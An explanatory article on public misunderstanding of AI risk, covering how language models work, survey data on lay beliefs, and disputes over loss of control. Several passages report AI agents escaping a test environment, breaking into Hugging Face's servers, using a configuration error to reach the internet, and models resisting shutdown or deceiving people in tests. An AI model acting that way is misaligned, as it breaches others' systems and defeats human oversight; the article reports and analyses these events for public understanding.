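# Public misunderstanding of AI risk and the dispute over whether AI's critics are well informed

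## What is the dispute about, and what counts as misunderstanding AI risk?

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and about who understands it well enough to say. Two common claims in this debate are that chatbots such as ChatGPT only make things up and that AI may escape human control. These claims seem to contradict each other, because a machine that invents facts seems unlikely to take over anything. Writers who hold one often attribute the other to ignorance or salesmanship. In September 2026, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the American left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. A few weeks later, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, called the industry's extinction warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism".

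Both statements have some basis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) among the weaknesses of current systems, and it treats loss of control as a risk that deserves study. But the first statement is about text and the second is about machines that act, and they are linked by how companies build these systems.

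### How developers build a current system

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. In the first stage, pretraining, developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the correct token would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands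 of specialised chips.

The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrated this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old base model small enough to run on her laptop. GPT-2 continued her words as if they began a sentence in a history book, adding a passage about "the first president ever to resign under fire", a person who never existed. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, so its bad history is little evidence about newer models, but the reply does show a base model continuing a question instead of answering it.

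Post-training changes that form. Developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and good replies. They then have it produce its own replies and reward the better ones, judged by human preferences or, for mathematics and code, by whether the answer is correct. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this work alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. He considers it a mistake to picture an untouched text predictor with a removable filter on top. Companies also add separate filters, which is one reason the picture is tempting. Recent models have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has helped most in mathematics, coding and science.

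When someone uses the finished model, its weights stay fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. So the model still literally predicts tokens, although training has changed which ones it favours. Whether such a machine can understand anything is a separate question.

A model is also only one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content filters and links to other applications. To use a tool, the model writes a search query or a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The right tool can greatly improve a model's performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, which let a language model query the databases of a US government biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a genomics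 test on which language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Piper used one built on Claude, Anthropic's model. She asked it to find a base model that her laptop could run, and within five minutes it had chosen GPT-2 and installed it. In another window, Claude was repairing a video game that she had modified. It found her screenshot of a crash, read the error message and changed the code. One user's good experience is weak evidence, and a reader commented under the article that Claude's bugs had taken so long to trace that the reader broke even on time at best. But both were describing a program that edits files, which a chat window doesn't do.

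### Four things that people call misunderstanding

A charge of ignorance about AI can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

A person can be wrong about how a system works. Lin reports from user studies that people mistake a chatbot's generated answer for something it looked up. A model without a search tool composes its answer from patterns in its weights, and the same process produces both true and invented answers. Technical documentation can settle a point like this.

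A person can be wrong about what a system can do now. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case, lawyers overestimated a chatbot's reliability and filed citations to decisions it had made up. Someone who insists in 2026 that a language model can only chat makes the opposite mistake. Claims about current abilities need a date and a named system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, reports that most experts agreed AI could not carry out multiday projects independently. Anyone repeating that claim a year later would need to check whether it still holds.

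A person can misunderstand an argument about AI risk. In September 2026 a columnist, in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, argued that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it "lacks a mind". The columnist does take misuse by humans seriously, and calls that summer's main security breach extremely bad. But the usual definitions of loss of control do not mention minds. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts an existing distinction between active loss of control, in which systems circumvent or oppose human oversight,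 and passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to machines because of competitive pressure or because they trust them. Even a good argument against machine consciousness does not rule out either form.

Some disputes arise because definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses it more broadly. In Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, he says that significant loss of control events are already happening. Jones maintains that none of the industry's warnings, including loss of control, has come to pass. Russell and Jones may both be well informed. Jones's claim about loss of control is defensible under the report's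 definition, because companies regained control after the incidents of 2026, and Russell's is defensible under the EU's definition.

Finally, people disagree over forecasts and values, which doesn't mean they misunderstand AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Clément Delangue, who heads the AI platform Hugging Face, calls the probability of an existential catastrophe close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The article adds that Delangue's figure is a personal assessment, not a measured rate. Hubinger's is too. One of them may turn out to be badly wrong, but nobody can currently show this by pointing to a fact he has overlooked. People's values also affect how large a chance of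 disaster they will tolerate, and whether they think a speculative catastrophe should compete for attention with existing harms.

The categories overlap a little. A forecast may rest on a false belief about what AI systems can do, in which case the belief is an error but the forecast itself is not. Later sections apply this division to alarming claims as well as dismissive ones.

### Who takes part

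Capability critics argue that AI systems can do much less than others claim. They include Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, whom Piper was answering, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

Researchers worried about loss of control think AI systems may come to act against human wishes in ways people cannot reliably stop or correct. Russell is one of these researchers, and so is the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

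Researchers who stress present harms want scrutiny of what companies do today, from their use of copyrighted work to careless security. In the Arabic-language article *Is AI Really Getting Out of Control?*, Mhairi Aitken, formerly of the Alan Turing Institute in London, tells Sparkes that if anything has gone off the rails, it is the people who develop the models.

Companies and promoters build, sell or finance AI systems and profit when customers and investors believe the technology is powerful. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the developers most prominent in the events of 2026.

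Many people belong to more than one group. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, collects warnings about loss of human control from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who are also the industry's chief salesmen. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* finds this suspicious, because awe attracts funding and talk of what AI might decide on its own draws attention away from what its makers choose to do with it. That motive may be real, but it does not show whether a warning is true, and it does not explain the warnings of Hinton, who gave up his post at Google. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also fits more than one group. He doubts that any current system has real intelligence, yet he tells Sparkes that AI carries a genuine but limited danger worth planning for.

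### From the "stochastic parrots" paper to the training pauses

Warnings about superhuman AI are older than chatbots; the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The present dispute took much of its vocabulary from a March 2021 paper in which Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called models that join words by probability, without reference to meaning, "stochastic parrots". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hinton left Google in spring 2023, and that May industry leaders and researchers signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and commissioned a standing scientific review. This led to the International AI Safety Report series, which includes the 2026 edition by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026).

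Both sides of the argument took stronger positions in 2025. Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The February 2026 review took neither side, concluding that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control in the strict sense but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

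In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. In the following weeks Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that some of their models had hacked outside organisations during security tests, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that more than 1,000 staff of AI companies signed a petition in late July for a mechanism to slow development. On 18 August OpenAI said it was slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

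The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers seriously think the technology might "kill us all" before the decade is out. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slower pace. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of a pause in training its most advanced models to 26 September. Two days later, the company delayed the release of a new model. Training resumed on 1 October after changes to security, but the public learned of it only on 23 October, from an announcement reported in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

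Industry critics answer that many of these episodes were security lapses by the companies. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though it acknowledges in its headline that recent developments have led increasingly worried researchers to call for a slowdown. A company's lapse and a model's unwanted action can occur in the same event. In the September incident that led to the pause, OpenAI had left a configuration error in place, and one of its research models used the error to reach the internet.

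## What do most people believe about how AI works and what it can do?

Almost every American adult had heard of AI well before the training pauses of autumn 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 96% said they had heard or read at least a little about it. In the same survey, 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in December 2022, though nearly all of that rise had happened by June 2025. Chatbot users made up 49% of adults, and 18% of all adults felt extremely or very confident about using chatbots.

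Pew also added an open-ended question about what type of AI comes to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI or language models at 6%. Search engines were named by 3%, and AI agents by less than half of one per cent. People may know about more than the first thing they think of, and the survey came before that summer's agent break-ins. Still, the answers affect how to read other polls. When a pollster asks Americans about "AI" without defining it, roughly a third probably think first of a chatbot or a language model, and hardly anyone thinks first of the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

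Most Americans, including most daily AI users, don't know what "LLM" stands for. On 7 April, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked what the letters stand for. Of these, 34% answered correctly and 48% were not sure. Knowledge varied more with age than with AI use, as 60% of Generation Z answered correctly, compared with 18% of baby boomers and 41% of daily AI users. This is a weak test, because a person can know how chatbots work without knowing the abbreviation. YouGov also made a mistake in its own article, where a heading states that more than four in five Americans use AI every day. The figures underneath show that 81% have ever used it and 18% use it daily.

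### What happens when someone asks a chatbot a question

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults from web panels between 1 and 6 August 2025. They asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds, and offered four descriptions. Searchlight published the percentages who chose the two most popular wrong answers. The other two percentages and the comparisons between groups come from *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), an education researcher's analysis of the public dataset.

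| Answer | Share | How it fits current chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Wrong about the model; partly right about products that search the web or a document store |
| It guesses what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Counted as correct; true of each step, but leaves out tools and post-training |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Wrong |
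| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | Wrong |

Mishra concludes that 72% of Americans got it wrong. The shares add up to 100%, so Searchlight apparently gave people no "don't know" option. If everyone had picked at random, each answer would have received 25%, and the 28% for next-word prediction is within the survey's 3.2-point margin of error of that figure. Some people who chose the right answer were therefore probably guessing, as were some who chose the database. But random guessing can't explain why far more than 25% chose the database and far fewer chose the hidden human author.

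Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the belief. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same shares as in the whole sample.

The description that Mishra counts as correct is itself open to question, because it is close to "just autocomplete", which Lin lists first among the misconceptions about language models. Lin accepts that models train on next-token prediction, but considers it a mistake to treat the training objective as a full account of the finished product. Mishra's answer is still the best of the four options, and a later section considers whether next-word prediction is a fair description at all.

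The "database" answer is harder to mark right or wrong. An educational card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) gives the standard correction, that a language model cannot look anything up by itself, but adds that products now have lookup tools outside the model. Developers can also attach a database of documents that the chatbot queries during a conversation, according to the technical primer in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). Many chatbots could already search the web when Searchlight ran its survey, so a respondent who had just watched one do so and then chose "database" was describing something that had happened.

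Even then, the word "exact" makes the answer wrong, because the model still composes the reply itself after a search. The *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* card warns that what the model writes may not match what the browser finds. So a chatbot can link to a real page and misstate what is on it, and someone who pictures a database has little reason to check for this.

The other two answers are wrong for any current chatbot built on a language model. Some people may have got the idea of a script from the hidden written instructions that companies give their chatbots, or from older customer-service bots, which chose from prepared replies. But a script could not cover the questions that people ask ChatGPT. Together, 27% of respondents chose these two answers, which are false of the whole product. Another 45% hold a view that is false of the model but partly true of some products.

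A more careful question would say which kind of chatbot it means. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 61 non-experts, using a quiz about a chatbot that cannot search the web. For that kind of chatbot, the database answer is wrong.

Searchlight also asked how AI systems learn to write. According to Mishra, 39% gave the most accurate answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and older people chose this answer more often. Another 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The answer about rules describes an earlier style of software. The answer about typed replies has some truth in it, because post-training does use replies that people have written, but the model learns most of its language ability in pretraining.

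People probably picture a database because they use chatbots to look things up. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI, 80% of AI users had used AI to find information or get recommendations. Looking up the answer to a question was also the most common use in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), at 60%, ahead of getting clarification on complex topics, at 40%. Search engines also blur the difference between AI and lookup by showing AI-written summaries above their ordinary results, and 60% of the adults in Pew's survey read these. This explanation is an inference, because none of these polls asked people why they picture a database. It would explain why regular users are no better informed than anyone else, since getting a usable answer to a question does nothing to contradict the idea of a lookup.

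### Whether people know that chatbots make things up

When Searchlight asked people what it means for an AI to hallucinate, 51% chose the correct answer, that it makes things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question tests whether people know a piece of jargon, so someone who has caught ChatGPT inventing a book title could still get it wrong if they had never heard that called a hallucination. Mishra nevertheless presents the result as half the public not knowing that AI can make things up.

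Non-users did slightly better than users on this question, by 52% to 49%. Mishra finds that surprising but also calls the gap small. It is too small to interpret, because the margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and wider for any group within it. The safer reading is that users and non-users know the term about equally well.

Surveys that avoid the jargon find more awareness that AI can be wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a representative US survey of 1,503 people from May 2025, three months before Searchlight's, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March how often people can trust information that AI generates, 27% said hardly ever, 49% said only some of the time, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. In Pew's survey, 45% of those who don't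 use chatbots gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason.

Mishra worries that people who picture a lookup of verified facts will trust the output too much. That is plausible, but in these surveys nearly half of Americans picture a database and only about a fifth trust AI's information most of the time, so many of them must imagine a database with errors in it. They probably expect the outdated or missing entries of a faulty database, and don't realize that a language model can invent a court decision, complete with a case number, and present it in the same tone as a real one. Stated distrust also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Quinnipiac's analysts remarked on the contradiction that 51% of Americans use AI for research while so few of them trust it.

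People seem to know less about failures that, unlike false answers, users can't detect by checking. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 960 US participants that used scenarios drawn from real incidents. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failure each scenario illustrated. The results suggest that people can be competent at using generative AI yet unaware of potentially harmful ways companies develop it.

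### What people think AI can already do

In Searchlight's survey, 86% of Americans correctly answered the simplest question about AI's abilities, saying that chatbots write and answer questions with text. The rest chose playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets in almost equal numbers. The survey's answer key is fair as a description of what a chat window is for, although agents built on the same models can now work in a spreadsheet.

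The polling firm Bryson Gillette set a longer test in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm listed various abilities and asked people when AI would have each one: already, within 2–3 years, in 4–9 years, in 10 or more years, or never. People could also say that they were not sure. Bryson Gillette scored each person out of 16 and classed 12 or more correct answers as high knowledge (24% of the sample), 8 to 11 as moderate (61%) and 7 or fewer as low (15%).

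Many people knew that AI can recommend films and products and translate correctly. Many also gave the expected answer that AI cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent people from shutting it down, so the common error on these two items was to underestimate current systems.

How much this proves depends on the answer key, and Bryson Gillette's report doesn't say who wrote it or on what evidence. The report marks some abilities as ones AI already has, but doesn't explain which answers counted as correct for the others. In 2025, nobody could have known whether "within 2–3 years" or "never" was the right answer for when an AI would be able to run a company.

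Some of the items are also loosely worded. "Deceive" can mean giving a false answer that fools someone, which any chatbot can do, or misleading a person in pursuit of a goal, the sense that worries safety researchers. By autumn 2025 researchers had reported models resisting shutdown in artificial tests, but someone using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes would never have seen this. "Already can" is a defensible answer to both items, but a respondent who thought they referred to everyday behaviour had some reason to say no.

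The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, had an interest in the subject because its stated purpose since 2014 has been to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), presents the results as a mandate for strong, independent oversight. That interest doesn't make the answer key wrong, but people who already share the institute's worries could earn points on the two alarming items without knowing the evidence. This matters for interpreting any link between scores and concern, which a later section discusses. Whether three-fifths of Americans count as "moderate" also depends on where Bryson Gillette set the cutoffs and how many easy items it included.

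Those two items come closest in these surveys to testing what people know about agents. Other questions about agents measure comfort. YouGov asked how much people would let an AI agent spend on shopping without their final approval. 56% would not let it shop for them at all, and 24% would insist on approving every transaction. People could give either answer whether or not they understood agents. So it remains largely unknown how many people realise that a language model can run commands, install software and keep working after they have left the keyboard. Pew found that almost nobody thinks of agents first, which suggests that the number may be low, but this evidence is indirect and predates the widely reported incidents.

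### Surveys outside the United States

Most of the detailed evidence is American. Surveys elsewhere tend to ask people how familiar they are with AI rather than test their knowledge of it, which is called AI literacy. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents across several countries had at least some familiarity with generative AI. Familiarity was highest in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates and lowest in France and Cameroon. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), 330 participants answered a 31-question survey in which they rated their own understanding of what tools such as ChatGPT do.

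In Bryson Gillette's data, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge only loosely track what they know. Of those who scored high on its quiz, 35% said they had a working knowledge of AI, compared with 24% of those who scored low. So even if many people call themselves familiar with AI, they can't necessarily say how a chatbot produces an answer. The ratings may also reflect how modest people are or how much they use AI.

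A Finnish study came closer to testing knowledge, though it surveyed students instead of a national sample. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) asked 162 first-year students on an introductory computing course why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The course had not yet covered machine learning. The students answered in their own words, so they could give mistaken explanations that a multiple-choice survey would miss if its writers hadn't thought of them. Some thought the model had searched the web badly, which resembles the American belief in a database. Others thought it had failed to translate English results into Finnish, an error that no American questionnaire would have offered. Pope and Tedre counted 37 mentions of such misconceptions.

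### Whether AI has experiences

The quiz item about genuine emotions assumes that AI has none. That view is common among lay people and AI researchers, although nobody has a test that could settle it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to a representative sample of 825 US adults and to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain, which covers what philosophers usually call consciousness and sentience.

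Members of the public gave a median probability of 5% that AI systems already had subjective experience, and researchers gave 1%. The median probabilities that AI would have it by 2034 were 30% for the public and 25% for researchers, and by 2100 they were 60% and 70%. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups when they combined the answers into full forecasts. However, the public gave a higher median probability that AI will never have subjective experience, at 25% compared with 10% among researchers.

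The public's mean estimate for current systems was about 16%, three times its median, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The researchers' mean was about 12%. Few people in either group therefore strongly believe that today's chatbots feel something, but some in both take the possibility seriously.

The public and researchers disagreed about which tasks require consciousness. Most members of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No capability on the list drew that answer from a majority of researchers. This disagreement bears on the TechCentral.ie columnist's argument, which relies on AI's lack of a mind. Someone who believes that skilled work requires feelings will naturally see the absence of feelings as a limit on what a machine can do, but most researchers reject that inference.

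Dreksler and colleagues collected the answers in May 2024, before the agents and reasoning models of the next two years, so opinions may have changed since. Machine learning experts are also not necessarily experts on consciousness. Both groups seemed aware of this, since they rated neuroscientists and psychologists among the most important sources of expertise, alongside technical AI researchers and AI ethicists. The median respondent in each group gave a 60% chance that anyone would be able to tell whether an AI has experiences.

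### How interfaces and descriptions shape lay beliefs

Chat products do little to help people understand how the model works. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat window presents a reply as one block of finished text, so the user never sees that the model ran again for every token. Lin cites user studies in which people misunderstood what a chatbot stores and reuses. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, but the product may save notes or old chats and insert them into later conversations. To the user, this looks as if the model had learned something.

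Lin also cites work showing that human-like cues in an interface change how accurate and how risky people judge a system to be. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants took flattery or an authoritative tone as the system's attempt to persuade them and credited it with intentions, while others insisted that such replies were merely text prediction. Experience also seems to matter. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that novices read nonsensical output as something the model did of its own accord, which made them uneasy about AI in general. People with a computing background or long practice took it for an error and carried on.

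These studies observe beliefs without showing what caused them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models generate text, another presented the models as tools for certain tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions. All three had the same introduction, conclusion and primer on how models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

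The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups combined. It raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47), and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but had no detectable effect on ratings of physiological ones. The effect of this single short video was small, but it appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. People who had watched no video already rated language models fairly high on thinking and very low on feeling, so there was little belief in machine emotions to reduce.

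The group that watched the companion video saw more of a mind in language models but trusted their output less than the group that watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). In the follow-up, participants also answered factual questions with the help of replies from a fictitious model called Theta. Some replies contradicted themselves, such as one that included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving is completely banned in the area. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on contradictory replies. This gives some support to Mishra's view that knowing how AI works protects users, although the task was artificial and half of the replies were wrong by design.

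Teaching people how AI works is hard. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. But scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson. Lincroft and colleagues' own tool lets people trace, layer by layer, how a model forms a prediction. They compared it with an existing tool that explains the model's architecture and could not detect a difference in how much the two groups knew afterwards.

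Pope and Tedre had more success by letting students train a miniature language model in their own browsers. In the one-week exercise, students chose the training text and watched the output turn from random characters into readable sentences. Mentions of misconceptions such as the failed web search fell from 37 to 10, and the share of students who blamed the training data for wrong output rose from 13% to 38%. There was no comparison group, so some students may have repeated what the exercise had just shown them. Many now wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That is a good explanation for errors in a model with a few million parameters trained on a handful of children's stories, but it is much weaker at explaining why a commercial chatbot trained on a large part of the public internet still invents references.

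## Which AI risks worry the public, and which worry specialists?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute asked Americans what worried them about AI. Job losses were the most common worry, chosen by 42%, while 35% chose privacy, 33% misinformation, 32% loss of control and 12% extinction. These shares total more than 100%, so people could choose several worries. Everyday harms came first, but loss of control was only three points behind privacy, almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the same survey, 45% thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

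A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month produced a different order. According to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 77% of 4,446 adults worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Two-thirds feared that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% worried about how much electricity AI needs. These figures are far higher than Searchlight's, probably because Ipsos asked about each worry separately and didn't make people choose between them. The jobs item is also easy to agree with because "too many" already implies that the job losses are excessive.

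In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Another 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% were not sure. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, where 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. They were most pessimistic about data security, with roughly seven in ten expecting AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expecting it to be more secure. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, but they were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, at 48%.

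A University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between 17 February and 20 March, found nearly the same overall result. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years and 42% a negative one. Expectations varied widely by subject, with 57% expecting AI to help medical research but only 19% the economy, 17% mental health, 14% household utility bills and 5% relations with China. Among people with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Loss of control was not one of the seven subjects, so the survey can't show how it would have compared.

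### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed the order

Several pollsters surveyed the public on the subject again in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half rated promoting innovation as highly, and slightly fewer gave that rating to competing with China. Human control and jobs thus ranked about equally in this poll, whereas human control was ten points behind jobs in Searchlight's. The comparison is weak because AP-NORC asked about the government's priorities and people could rate all of them highly.

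The two worries can go together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for that article, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Searchlight's figure for extinction, 13 months earlier, was 12%. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Searchlight had people choose their worries, while Quinnipiac asked them to rate one threat on its own, and only as something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who worries mainly about her job could leave extinction out of her choices for Searchlight and still tell Quinnipiac that it concerns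 her.

Pollsters have to repeat a question to measure a real change in opinion, and the answers to the questions they repeated changed very little. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed since March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast, and about two-thirds had told Pew the same in February, before any of the incidents.

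In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. So people had not simply missed the news. The likelier explanation is that most Americans were already uneasy about AI and the incidents fitted what they expected.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Humans using AI to harm humanity was the choice of 52%, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people misusing them. No pollster seems to have asked Americans to rank the same risks both before July and after the incidents, so nobody can be certain whether the ranking changed.

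Headlines made the change look larger than it was. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. People can believe that it could without being terrified, just as most drivers know they could crash without being terrified of it.

### How the questions shape the answers

Some of the largest differences between polls reflect the answer choices more than public opinion. Pew let people say that AI's effect on their own lives would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did. Another 19% were not sure. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and reported no such middle category, only 13% who gave no opinion. It found that 34% expected more good than harm and 53% more harm than good, while Pew found 23% positive and 31% negative. A writer could accurately cite Quinnipiac to show that a majority of Americans expect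 harm, or Pew to show that the public is divided.

The choice of survey items matters as much. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI* reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 Californians by TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns on technology and the economy. Deepfakes ranked first among their concerns, at 64%, followed by disinformation at 59%. Someone who fears fake videos might tick "misinformation" on one list, "political chaos" on another and "deepfakes" on a third. If a pollster splits one fear into several items, each may look smaller, and a fear that isn't listed won't appear in the ranking.

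The word "AI" is also ambiguous. When Pew asked people what they first associate with it, they named chatbots far more often than agents. A person who says that AI will be bad for society may be thinking of students cheating with ChatGPT, a customer service line with no humans on it, or a machine that nobody can switch off. Quinnipiac avoided some of this confusion by naming "autonomous AI agents", but probably introduced another, because many respondents may not know what an agent is. Both kinds of answer have some value, but a poll about "AI" measures a general mood better than it measures beliefs about a particular risk.

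Nearly all of these polls are also American, and Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries and found that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Insider reported the results in a Russian-language article, *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*, whose headline says that only the West fears AI, though the article itself lists Egypt and Palestine. Anxiety was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior researcher at Gallup, said his team could not yet explain the pattern. The news site 404 Media suggested that Americans are negative because they keep hearing AI company staff say the technology could wipe out life on Earth. That may be part of the explanation, but nobody has tested it,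 and it doesn't obviously explain the result in Egypt.

### How the public compares with people who work on AI

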